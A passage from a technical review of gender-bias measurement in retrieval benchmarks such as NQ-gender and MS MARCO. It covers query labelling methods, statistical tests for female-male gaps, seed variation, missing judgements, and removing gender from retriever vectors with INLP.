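For 4.4% of queries, the three workers all chose different categories. Random choices among the four categories would have produced this for 37.5% of queries, so the workers clearly shared some understanding of the task. But two votes out of three were enough for a label, and Rekabsaz and Schedl don't report how many labels were unanimous.

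The definition of a female or male query covers gendered words such as "queen", words that imply a gender such as "pregnant", and the names of people such as Nelson Mandela. It therefore mixes the gender of the words with the gender of the person named. Workers may also have to guess a person's gender from their name. A worker who has never heard of Elle McKinnon can label "how old is elle mckinnon?" only by her first name, unless they look her up.

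At least one label also looks wrong. The published examples for "other or multiple genders" include "is g dragon gay", but G-Dragon is a male singer and being gay is not a gender, so the query should be male under the researchers' definition. This is only one of 3,750 labels, but it suggests that the smallest category is not limited to queries about people who are neither female nor male.

How the pool was chosen matters when other researchers use these labels to compare ranking quality. A query about a woman was likely to enter the pool if a system returned passages full of female words, which often means it had found passages about the right woman. If every system returned passages with few gendered words, the query probably stayed out. The same applies to queries about men. The pool may therefore contain too many queries that retrievers handle well, which could raise one group's average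 more than the other's.

### A classifier trained on the crowd labels

The crowd-labelled set has only a few thousand queries, which is small compared with MS MARCO, and paying workers to label the rest would be expensive. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, trained a classifier to label them instead. They trained it on the 3,709 female, male and non-gendered queries in the crowd-labelled set and left out the other 41, which were too few to learn from.

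The researchers compared eight models by five-fold cross-validation, training each model on four fifths of the queries, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had been the test set. The best model, a version of BERT, gave the same label as the crowd for 85.6% of queries. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, was 0.82 for female queries, 0.87 for male and 0.86 for neutral. All eight models did worst on female queries, perhaps because these had the fewest training examples.

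Bigdeli and colleagues then ran the BERT classifier on 51,827 other MS MARCO queries. It labelled 48,200 as neutral, 2,222 as male and 1,405 as female. *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers* (Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2022) used 1,405 queries of each gender to measure a gap in ranking quality. Le and colleagues still used the classifier in 2026, but only to find neutral queries and discard the rest.

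The classifier's 86% accuracy in cross-validation is limited evidence that its new labels are right, because neutral queries made up less than half of the training data but 93% of the queries it went on to label. If it mistook just 1% of the roughly 48,000 neutral queries for female ones, about 480 of the 1,405 female queries would be wrong, or roughly a third. The true error rate could be lower than cross-validation suggests, since the crowd-labelled queries all came from a pool with strongly gendered results, and ordinary queries about passport renewal should be easier to recognise as neutral. Checking a few hundred of the new labels by hand would give a direct estimate of the error rate.

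Bigdeli and colleagues checked the labels indirectly by running LIWC, a program that counts words by category, on the documents judged relevant to each group of queries. Documents for female queries mostly contained female references, and documents for male queries mostly contained male ones. This is good evidence that the labels are right on average, but it doesn't show that individual labels are accurate, because the pattern would probably still appear even if a third of the female labels were wrong.

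How such errors affect a gap depends on which queries the classifier mislabels. If it splits similar neutral queries between the female and male groups, the gap shrinks. If it tends to label neutral questions about health as female and neutral questions about sport as male, the gap will partly measure the difference between health and sport queries.

### Looking people up in Wikidata

Researchers can look up a person's gender instead of guessing it from their name. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, did this with Wikidata, a public database whose entries on people include gender. They counted the people who appear in popular benchmarks and did not measure how well any system answered. Gor and colleagues also used Wikidata, in a study of question-answering accuracy.

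Kraft and colleagues analysed 20 datasets, including Natural Questions. Some datasets come with links to Wikipedia articles, which lead to Wikidata entries. For example, in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, "Did the Queen have any brothers or sisters?" is linked to Elizabeth II. For the remaining datasets, the researchers used entity linking, in which a program finds names in the text and matches them to database entries.

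The comparison of male and female entities covered only datasets with more than 30 entities of recorded gender. The datasets drawn from Wikipedia, such as SQuAD and TriviaQA, had many more men than women. DROP, a reading test, was imbalanced because its passages include summaries of American football games. WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test everyday knowledge, had the most even ratios. People who are neither male nor female were absent or almost absent from all the datasets.

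In CommonsenseQA, another test of everyday knowledge, Kraft and colleagues found only 28 male and 5 female entities, so they also counted gendered words. The words "he", "man" or "his" appeared in 179 questions, and "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in 49. Gender is often irrelevant to these questions, as in one that asks what a man working on his sculpture was practising.

Occupations also differed. In WinoGrande and GSM8K, the ten most common occupations for men included several kinds of athlete, while those for women leaned towards entertainment. The GSM8K result needs caution because most characters in its school maths problems are invented people with only a first name. If such a character has a recorded occupation, the program has presumably matched the name to somebody famous. The finding may therefore reflect which celebrities have common first names more than the content of the problems.

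Kraft and colleagues also read the papers behind 30 benchmarks to find out who had written and labelled them. Human annotators worked on 29 of the benchmarks. For 17 of those, including Natural Questions, the papers gave no demographic information about the annotators, and no paper reported their gender or ethnicity. Kraft and colleagues therefore could not test whether the annotators' backgrounds had influenced the content, so the imbalance could still come entirely from the source material.

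Labelling queries with Wikidata relies on a record that other people can check, and it works for thousands of queries with little effort. Wikidata can also supply the gender of the answer, which a word list cannot. But it can't label queries that neither name a person nor have one as the answer, and it doesn't show whether a query has a gender constraint. A researcher also has to decide which person counts. Kraft and colleagues included people in both questions and answers, which suits a count of who appears. To measure a gap in ranking quality, a researcher would need a rule for questions such as one that names a man and has his wife as the answer.

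### Eight queries under each method

The table applies each method to eight queries. An asterisk marks a label or judgement that the researchers published, and the other entries follow from their rules. The classifier has no column because it approximates the crowd labels, and its errors can't be predicted from a query's wording.

| Query | NQ-gender | MS MARCO crowd labels | Wikidata, person in the question | Wikidata, person in the answer |
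|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the first female prime minister of Finland? | Female*, constraint | Female | None | Female |
| Who was the first prime minister of Finland? | Neutral* | Non-gendered | None | Male |
| Who was the actress that played Bee | Female, no constraint* | Female | None, unless the program recognises the character | Female |
| Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3? | Female, constraint* | Female | None | Female |
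| Who starred in O Brother Where Art Thou? | Neutral* | Non-gendered, unless "brother" misleads the workers | None | Male |
| who was oprah winfrey | Neutral, because it has no gendered word | Female* | Female | None |
| how old is tom selleck | Not included | Male* | Male | None |
| earliest pregnancy symptoms | Not included | Female* | None | None |

No query has the same label in all four columns. The methods agree most when the query contains a word such as "female" or "sister", and disagree when it names a person or only implies a gender.

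Crowd workers labelled the Oprah Winfrey query female, but it would be counted as neutral in the NQ-gender experiment unless someone removed queries like it by hand. This is because it contains "who", so it passes the filter for entity queries, but has no gendered word.

The female–male gap therefore means something different on each benchmark. On Natural Questions, it is the difference in performance between questions with words like "actress" and questions with words like "brother". On MS MARCO, the female group includes questions about famous women, but also questions about pregnancy and mammograms, which have no close equivalent in the male group. A retriever that is worse at medical questions than at questions about celebrities' ages could show a gap on MS MARCO even if it handles questions about women and men equally well.

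### Binary and inferred gender

All of these methods compare only female and male queries. Seyedsalehi and colleagues argue in their book that binary labels leave out non-binary and transgender people and can hide how badly a search system serves them, which could do real damage when they search for health information. They also warn that gender is partly subjective and can change over time, so labels may reflect the annotators' own assumptions. Yet of the five query sets they list, only the one by Rekabsaz and Schedl has any queries labelled as something other than female, male or neutral.

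Researchers who use binary labels mostly defend them on practical grounds. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that treating gender as binary neglects its broader meaning, but say that technical constraints and the scope of their work made it necessary. The small size of the remaining category partly supports this defence. With only 41 queries, a single query whose relevant passage falls from first place out of the top ten would lower the group's average by 2.4 points. Some of the 41 aren't about people of other genders. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues met the same problem in a different part of their work. Only about 180 of some six million Wikipedia texts in one dataset had non-binary labels, and they left these texts out.

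This is a good reason not to report an average for non-binary people from the existing data, but it doesn't justify leaving the data as it is. Natural Questions and MS MARCO contain queries people happened to type, but a researcher could write a few hundred about non-binary public figures and have annotators judge the passages. Until someone does, results from NQ-gender or MS MARCO are evidence about female and male queries, and a gap of zero would not show that a retriever is fair to people of every gender.

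The objection to inferring gender is stronger for some queries than for others. Tom Selleck's gender is public record, so labelling a query about him as male involves hardly any guesswork. Inferring an unknown person's gender from a first name is riskier. The guess may be wrong, especially for names from cultures the annotator doesn't know, and publishing it could misgender someone who never agreed to appear in a dataset. Researchers could avoid much of this risk by looking people up and dropping those they can't find.

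Labels based on a query's topic are the hardest to defend. Counting every query about pregnancy as female treats sex and gender as the same thing, and the label is wrong for a pregnant trans man. Leaving such queries out would avoid this problem and make the measurement cleaner, because nobody needs to know a person's gender to find a good passage on the symptoms of pregnancy.

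## Calculating the gap between female and male queries

Once every query has a label, the gap takes one subtraction. Let $F$ be the set of female queries, $M$ the set of male queries, and $s(q)$ a retriever's nDCG@10 on query $q$. The female–male gap is

$$G=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{q\in F}s(q)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{q\in M}s(q)$$

Each query counts once, whether one person asked it or a million did.

Here is a toy set of five female and five male queries, each with one relevant passage:

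| | Rank of the relevant passage | nDCG@10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1, 1, 2, 3, not in top ten | 1.00, 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0 | 0.63 |
| Male | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 | 0.83 |

The gap is $0.63-0.83=-0.20$, and it comes entirely from one query. If the retriever had ranked that query's missing passage first, the two groups would have the same five scores and the gap would be zero.

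### Absolute and relative gaps

Researchers can also report the gap as a percentage, which can change which of two retrievers looks worse. Suppose retriever A has low scores and retriever B has high ones:

| | Female | Male | Gap | As a share of the male score | As a share of the female score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 20% | 25% |
| B | 0.54 | 0.60 | −0.06 | 10% | 11% |

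B has the larger absolute gap, but A's relative gap is about twice B's. The relative gap also depends on which score is the denominator. For A, "female queries score 20% lower" and "male queries score 25% higher" describe the same two scores, and a reader who sees only "a 25% difference" can't tell which score was the denominator.

In their MS MARCO study, Seyedsalehi and colleagues divided the gap by the female score, which gives larger percentages than dividing by the male score would. Of the three systems they compared, BM25 has the largest relative gap but the smallest absolute gap.

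A third option is to compare how far each group falls short of a perfect score. A's shortfall is 0.80 for female queries and 0.75 for male queries, so it is 7% larger for female queries. B's shortfalls are 0.46 and 0.40, so its shortfall is 15% larger for female queries and B looks worse again. All these percentages are correct, but which retriever looks better depends on which percentage a paper reports. The safest approach is to report the absolute gap and both averages, because readers can calculate any of the percentages from them.

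### How large a gap chance could produce

Both averages depend on which queries happen to be in the benchmark. A different few hundred questions about women would give a somewhat different female average, even with the same retriever. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. The standard error then estimates how far the measured result typically falls from the result for that whole population. For the difference between two separate groups it is

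$$\text{SE}(G)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n_F}+\frac{\sigma_M^2}{n_M}}$$

where $n_F$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of queries and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations of the scores within each group. By convention, a gap stands out from chance if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were zero, chance would produce one that large about one time in twenty. The toy gap of −0.20 has a standard error of about 0.21, so it is no evidence of anything.

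The following calculation for NQ-gender is an illustration, not a measured result. Suppose that the published 59/41 split applies to the queries with a gender constraint, which gives roughly 245 female and 171 male queries. Suppose also that nDCG@10 has a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups. That number is an assumption, though a plausible one, because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5. Then

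$$\text{SE}(G)=\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{245}+\frac{0.4^2}{171}}\approx 0.04$$

and one retriever's gap has to exceed about 0.08, or eight points, to stand out. The threshold falls as the groups grow:

| Female and male queries | Standard error | Smallest gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 245 and 171 (NQ-gender, if the split covers constrained queries) | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 481 and 335 (NQ-gender, if it covers all 816) | 0.028 | 0.06 |
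| 1,405 and 1,405 (the MS MARCO sets) | 0.015 | 0.03 |

A five-point gap on NQ-gender would therefore fall short under either reading of the split.

With 245 and 171 queries, a true gap of eight points would go undetected about half the time because the measured gap would fall below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap would have to be about 11 points. A measured gap below the threshold is therefore unresolved and should not be reported as evidence of equal treatment. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) takes the same position on small subgroups. In that paper, a test detected a planted difference of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing the raw difference with a confidence interval, the group sizes and the smallest effect the test could detect.

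Ethayarajh (2020) calculated in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* that a gender-bias test in language technology would need about 11,900 examples to establish a five-point difference in accuracy with 95% confidence. The largest dataset then available for the task had 3,160. This calculation assumes the largest possible variance and uses a bound that holds for scores of any distribution, so it probably overestimates the data needed. But even the ordinary formula, with a standard deviation of 0.4, requires about 490 queries in each group for a measured gap of five points to be statistically significant, and the total of 980 is more than NQ-gender has.

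The formula also assumes that the queries are independent. If several ask about the same film or royal family, the retriever will tend to succeed or fail on them together, and the true standard error will be larger than the formula gives. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage. The effect on NQ-gender would probably be smaller, but measuring it would require grouping the queries by subject.

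### Paired and unpaired tests

Seyedsalehi and colleagues suggest a paired t-test for deciding whether a gap is significant. A paired test is the usual choice in retrieval research, where the aim is normally to compare two systems on the same queries. Sakai, in *Designing Test Collections That Provide Tight Confidence Intervals*, models the scores of systems $X$ and $Y$ on query $i$ as

$$x_i=\mu_X+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{Xi},\qquad y_i=\mu_Y+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{Yi}$$

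Here $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the systems' true averages, $\gamma_i$ is the effect of query $i$'s difficulty, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are leftover noise. Subtracting one score from the other cancels $\gamma_i$, which removes much of the variation. Sakai estimated that about 120 queries are enough to measure the difference in nDCG@10 between two systems to within 0.05.

Female queries such as "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?" have no matching male query, so differences in query difficulty within both groups affect the measured gap. With a standard deviation of 0.4, measuring the gap to within 0.05 requires about 490 queries in each group, or eight times Sakai's total.

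A paired test will still run on the MS MARCO sets, because they happen to contain 1,405 queries of each gender. But the pairs would depend only on the order of the two lists, so re-sorting one list would change the p-value. If the order is random, the result will usually be close to that of an unpaired test, and the mistake may matter little. If both lists were sorted by score, however, each query would be paired with one that scored similarly, and the p-value would be far too small.

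The simplest correct choice is an unpaired test, which divides the gap by the standard error given above. Another is the bootstrap, which, as Yuan and Zobel (2025) note in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution. For NQ-gender it would go as follows:

1. Draw 245 queries at random from the 245 female ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
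2. Do the same with the 171 male queries.
3. Calculate the gap between the two new groups.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the same bootstrap procedure to medical classifiers, with 1,000 resamples within each subgroup. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where it gives nearly the same interval as the formula. It is more useful for a relative gap, whose standard error is awkward to derive.

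Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, compared health questions in African American Language and White Mainstream English. They used paired tests to compare questions with versions they had rewritten in the other variety, and an unpaired test, the Mann–Whitney test, to compare questions written by different patients. With about 650 questions in each unpaired group, the gap in mean reciprocal rank was significant for five retrievers, at 0.040 to 0.091, but not for a sixth, at 0.034 ($p=0.10$). Assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 puts the significance threshold for groups of that size at about 0.043, so the assumption looks roughly right.

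Pairing scores by query helps when comparing two retrievers' gaps. Let $d(q)$ be the difference between the two retrievers' scores on query $q$. The mean of $d$ over female queries minus its mean over male queries is the difference between the two gaps, and each query's difficulty largely cancels within $d(q)$. By Sakai's estimates, the standard deviation of such differences is about 0.27. With 245 and 171 queries, the two gaps would then have to differ by about 0.05 to be distinguishable from chance, which is easier to establish than that either gap is real.

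### Many retrievers tested on the same queries

When 24 retrievers are tested on the same queries, their results are not independent. If the female group happens to include a dozen questions about obscure television characters, all 24 will probably do badly on them. A lower score on female queries from all 24 is therefore less surprising than 24 fair coins all landing heads, which has a chance of about one in 17 million.

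Suppose the error in one retriever's gap has a part with variance $v_{\text{shared}}$, which comes from the choice of queries and affects every retriever alike, and a part with variance $v_{\text{own}}$, which is peculiar to that retriever. The variance of the average gap over $J$ retrievers is

$$v_{\text{shared}}+\frac{v_{\text{own}}}{J}$$

Averaging over more retrievers shrinks only the second term, the variance that retrievers don't share. If three quarters of the variance in the NQ-gender illustration is shared, averaging over 24 retrievers lowers the standard error from 0.040 to 0.035 and the threshold from about 0.08 to 0.07. Averaging over a thousand would barely lower either further.

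*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, has a similar warning about its own results. Scores from three runs of one model had a standard deviation below half a point on every task measured, but the paper says not to use that figure to compare models because it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of test items. Random noise in retrieval likewise comes mainly from the choice of queries, according to *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019).

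When several retrievers agree on the gap for these queries, it is unlikely to be an accident of how one model was trained. Researchers would need to collect other queries to learn whether the gap appears there too.

### Variation between training runs

Chance variation between training runs can be large. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained their 25 MultiContrievers with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of the training data. They excluded one model, seed 13, because it scored between 2 and 20 points on every BEIR dataset even though its training looked normal. Retraining it three times gave the same result.

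The other 24 had nearly identical training losses and usually matched the original Contriever's average score on BEIR, but they differed widely on individual datasets. On ArguAna, a set of arguments and counterarguments, 20 of the 24 beat the original by up to 6.3 points. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, 19 beat it by up to 2.5 points. The best MultiContriever seeds also outscored all four dense retrievers that Thakur and colleagues had tested on three datasets, although only those four had been trained on labelled data.

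No seed was best on every dataset, and the model with the best average came first on only one. Seed 4 came first on Natural Questions but last on FiQA, and seed 5 came first on one set of scientific documents but last on another.

The comparison with the original Contriever slightly overstates the effect of the seed, because the original started from a version of BERT that was trained slightly differently. Other researchers have found much less variation. *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026) reports that one retriever's BEIR average had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points across five runs, although the standard deviation was 0.69 points on one small test set. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) found that Contriever's validation scores barely changed across three seeds under most training methods.

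These results are compatible with the MultiContriever ones. The runs in both of those papers started from an already trained model, whereas each MultiContriever started from a different BERT. When Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and changed only the order of the data, the order mattered less on average than the starting model. An average over all of BEIR also smooths out differences that show up on single datasets. A gender gap is calculated from a few hundred queries, so it is more like a result on a single dataset than an average over the whole benchmark. Yuan and Zobel found even larger variation over 100 seeds, with a standard deviation above 0.075 in most of their F1 scores, but they were classifying texts, so their numbers can't be applied to rankings.

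BEIR scores can vary across seeds without the gap varying. If a seed raises the female and male averages by three points each, the gap stays the same. But when a seed is best on one dataset and worst on another, the models have evidently learned to handle different kinds of query well, and those could easily include female and male ones. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. The standard error for a single model in the NQ-gender illustration would rise from 0.040 to 0.045, and the threshold from about 0.08 to 0.09. A study with one trained model can't estimate this variation across seeds, so its gap is weak evidence about the training method, even if it accurately describes that model.

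### Missing relevance judgements

Larger samples and more seeds don't help if the scores are wrong in a way that differs between the groups. Suppose a retriever puts a passage that answers the question first for every query, female and male, so the true gap is zero. For 90% of the male queries, that passage is the one the annotators marked. For the other 10%, it is a good passage nobody judged, and the marked passage comes second. For female queries the shares are 80% and 20%. The measured averages are

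$$\text{male}=0.9+0.1\times 0.63=0.96,\qquad \text{female}=0.8+0.2\times 0.63=0.93$$

which gives a gap of almost −0.04 for a retriever that serves both groups perfectly. If the marked passage drops out of the top ten in those cases, the measured gap is −0.10.

The error could equally hide a real gap. If the collection mentions famous men on more pages, male queries may have more good passages that nobody marked, which would make the male average too low. The direction of the error is hard to guess without checking.

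The way passages are selected for annotation can strongly affect how retrieval systems rank. In *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) built a test set meant to mark every relevant passage for each query, then kept only one marked passage per query and ranked 12 retrieval systems again. When they chose that passage at random, 3.2% of the pairs of systems were in the wrong order. The error rate was 15.1% when they chose the passage from the most popular article, and 19.2% when a retrieval system chose it. Natural Questions and MS MARCO both used a search engine to select what annotators saw. However, the queries in this experiment ask for lists, such as the names of First World War camouflage artists, and have 50 relevant passages on average, so errors should be smaller for questions with one answer.

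The problem also grows as retrievers improve. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) took top-five results that contained no marked document and used a language model to check whether they answered the question anyway. The model judged that they did in 28% of cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. The builders of the main collection had deliberately added many near-misses, and the trend was milder on a second benchmark with human judgements. Even so, a strong retriever could show a larger gender gap than BM25 partly because it finds more good passages that nobody has marked.

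Annotators also affect the gap by determining which queries stay in the benchmark. According to *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022), annotators found no answer for 38–45% of the queries, which then dropped out of training and testing, although modern systems could have answered around two thirds of them. If Bing failed more often on questions about women, the benchmark is missing the hardest female queries, and the female average is too high. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that this kind of selection can invalidate comparisons between groups unless researchers state their assumptions about how it happened.

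### Queries that fail completely

A mean combines two things that matter differently to a searcher: how often the retriever finds nothing useful, and how well it ranks the answer when it does find one. If $f$ is the share of queries with no relevant passage in the top ten and $m$ is the mean score on the rest, the group's average is

$$\bar{s}=(1-f)\,m$$

In the toy set, female queries have an $f$ of 0.2 and an $m$ of 0.78, while male queries have an $f$ of 0 and an $m$ of 0.83. Most of the gap comes from the one failed female query. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers use the mean by default and rarely check whether it matches their views on how a system's benefits should be distributed. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) recommends checking for people the system serves badly even when the average is good.

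The choice of summary can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example of two groups that both average 0.80, 20% of the female queries fail and none of the male ones do. But a Mann–Whitney test would favour the female queries because, like rank-biserial correlation, it depends on how often a query from one group outscores a query from the other. The right passage comes first for 80 of the 100 female queries but only 46 of the male ones, so the female query scores higher in 43% of these comparisons and lower in 20%.

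Failure rates need large samples too. If 20% of 245 female queries and 15% of 171 male queries fail, the difference of five percentage points has a standard error of nearly four points, so it isn't statistically significant. Some of those queries may also have scored zero only because nobody had judged the relevant passages they returned. Identifying them by hand would take about 750 judgements, ten passages for each of roughly 75 failed queries.

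## What neutral queries control for

A low score on gendered queries could mean that a retriever handles gender badly, or that it handles questions about people badly. Neutral entity queries help separate these explanations. If a retriever does equally badly on "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?" and "Who was the first prime minister of Finland?", the problem probably affects entity queries in general. If a change to the retriever lowers scores on gendered queries but not on neutral ones, it has probably damaged something that only gendered queries depend on.

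Other studies use neutral queries to measure bias directly, not as a control. Rekabsaz and Schedl measured bias using only their 1,765 non-gendered queries, because a search about a queen should return passages full of female words, which are not a sign of prejudice. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) still uses 1,765 non-gendered queries to compare a new ranking model with older ones. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe a smaller set of 215 queries, such as "how important is a governor?", chosen because two reviewers agreed that a gender lean in the results would be socially harmful. These studies measure bias by the male and female words in the results, whereas neutral queries used as a control test whether the right passage still ranks highly.

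### Measuring how much gender a vector contains

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made the clearest use of the control when they removed gender from their retrievers' vectors and checked which queries' results got worse. They first needed to measure how easily someone could recover gender from a vector, which they call extractability. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from the vector alone, in this case the gender of the person a biography describes.

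A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because a probe with enough training data can memorise labels that have little to do with the vectors. For example, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict a label assigned to each word at random. On the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, the first probe was 93.7% accurate and the second was 96.3% accurate.

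Their alternative is to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Suppose Alice has both the vectors and the labels, while Bob has only the vectors. If Alice ignores the vectors, each label costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels, and all $n$ labels cost

$$L_{\text{uniform}}=n\log_2 K$$

She can do better by sending the labels in blocks. The first block, of $m$ labels, goes at full price. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on it, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction is nearly free and a confident mistake is expensive. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

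$$L_{\text{online}}=m\log_2 K-\sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block }b}\log_2 p_b(y_j\mid x_j)$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks, $y_j$ and $x_j$ are the label and vector of item $j$, and $p_b$ is the probability from the probe that Alice and Bob trained on all the blocks before block $b$. This total is small only if the probe learns quickly, which is possible when the vectors contain the label in a simple form. In the part-of-speech test, the real labels took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302, although the random ones had the higher accuracy.

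Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report the ratio of the two totals:

$$\text{compression}=\frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

A compression of 1 means the vectors did not help predict gender. The main source of labels was BiasinBios, a set of web biographies with 255,710 training texts. With two genders, the uniform code uses one bit per text, or 255,710 bits. The MultiContrievers' gender compression was about 37, so the online code used about 6,900 bits. That is equivalent to giving the correct gender a probability of 98% for every text.

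### Removing gender from the vectors

To remove gender, the team used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier relies on one direction $u$, and a vector's position along $u$ determines the prediction.
2. Remove each vector's component in that direction by multiplying the vector by $I-uu^\top/\lVert u\rVert^2$.
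3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It will often find another direction that still predicts gender, so remove that too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commoner gender.

The steps combine into a single matrix $W$, and the retriever's score becomes

$$s(d,q)=Wf(q)\cdot Wf(d)$$

A toy example with two-entry vectors shows why this should affect some queries and not others. Let the first entry stand for gender, positive for female, and the second for "prime minister". A passage about a woman has the vector $(1,2)$ and one about a man has $(-1,2)$. The table gives the scores for a female query, $(1,2)$, and a neutral one, $(0,2)$:

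| Query | Woman's passage, before | Man's passage, before | Woman's passage, after | Man's passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without the first entry, the female query's scores no longer distinguish the two passages. The neutral query's scores don't change because they never depended on that entry.

The real retrievers behaved similarly. Compression fell to 1.4, equivalent to giving the correct gender a probability of about 61%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Scores on neutral entity queries did not change, but scores on gendered queries fell by about five points of nDCG@10. Those scores had been only about 15 to 19 points, so the retrievers lost between a quarter and a third of their performance on gendered queries.

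### Comparing the two changes

The result is a difference in differences, meaning the change in one group minus the change in the other:

$$D=\left(\bar{s}^{\,\text{after}}_{\text{gendered}}-\bar{s}^{\,\text{before}}_{\text{gendered}}\right)-\left(\bar{s}^{\,\text{after}}_{\text{neutral}}-\bar{s}^{\,\text{before}}_{\text{neutral}}\right)\approx-5-0=-5$$

INLP deletes whole directions, and a direction that predicts gender may also hold other information. If the deletion harmed the vectors in general, both groups should lose about the same amount, and the subtraction in $D$ would cancel that loss.

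Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues set out what other results would have meant:

| Gendered queries | Neutral queries | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Finding the answers didn't depend on the gender information |
| Fall | No change | Only gendered queries depend on it (the actual result) |
| Fall | Fall | All entity queries depend on some gender information, or the deletion damaged the vectors |

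The last row, a fall in both groups, has two possible explanations. Before the experiment, the team had found that a retriever's gender compression mostly failed to predict its scores on large benchmarks. One possible reason was that every query needs a little gender information and all the retrievers had more than enough. In that case, removing nearly all of it should have hurt neutral queries too. But general damage to the vectors would also have hurt both groups, so this result could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

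A loss of five points is probably too large to be noise, since the same queries appear before and after. If the test used the roughly 416 queries with a gender constraint, and each query's change has a standard deviation of 0.27 (Sakai's estimate for two systems on the same queries), the standard error is about 1.3 points and the loss is almost four times as large.

A second comparison supports the result without altering any vectors. Across the 24 retrievers, higher gender compression correlated with higher scores on gendered queries but not on neutral ones. If some random seeds had simply produced better retrievers, with more of every kind of information in their vectors, the neutral scores should have risen too.

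For Natural Questions as a whole, the main text of *MultiContrievers* reports no correlation, but its appendix lists a correlation of 0.42 as statistically significant. A weak correlation would make sense if a minority of the questions need gender information, though the team tested enough datasets that one or two significant results could arise by chance.

### Damage that neutral queries might miss

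Neutral queries show that INLP did little general damage, but not that it removed only gender from the gendered queries. For example, the deleted directions might also help distinguish family relationships, which matter for questions about sisters and brothers but rarely for questions about prime ministers.

The method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) has two further checks for this. It removes a property from a language model's vectors and measures how the model's behaviour changes. One check removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, which should do less harm than removing the property. The other gives the model the correct labels back, which should restore most of its performance if the missing property was the problem.

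INLP has sometimes failed the first check. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used it to remove three kinds of grammatical information from BERT. For two of the three, removing random directions damaged word prediction more than removing the grammatical information did. Removing grammatical dependencies cut accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it to 4.7%. Two other methods, mean projection and LEACE, removed far fewer directions and passed the check every time.

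This objection is weaker for the gender experiment. The grammatical labels had up to 45 categories, and INLP removed as many as 779 directions to erase one set of them. A two-way gender label needs only one direction per round, and damage on the scale seen in BERT would surely have lowered the neutral scores. Both checks would still be easy to add. A researcher could delete random directions from the retrievers' vectors and, in a separate test, put gender back as one extra entry to see whether the five points return.

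NQ-gender also contains a closer control than the neutral queries. About 400 of its queries have a gendered word but no gender constraint, such as "Who was the actress that played Bee". If scores on these queries also fell by five points, INLP would probably have disrupted how the retriever handles gendered words in general. If the scores stayed the same, there would be much stronger evidence that INLP removed information needed to answer the constrained queries.

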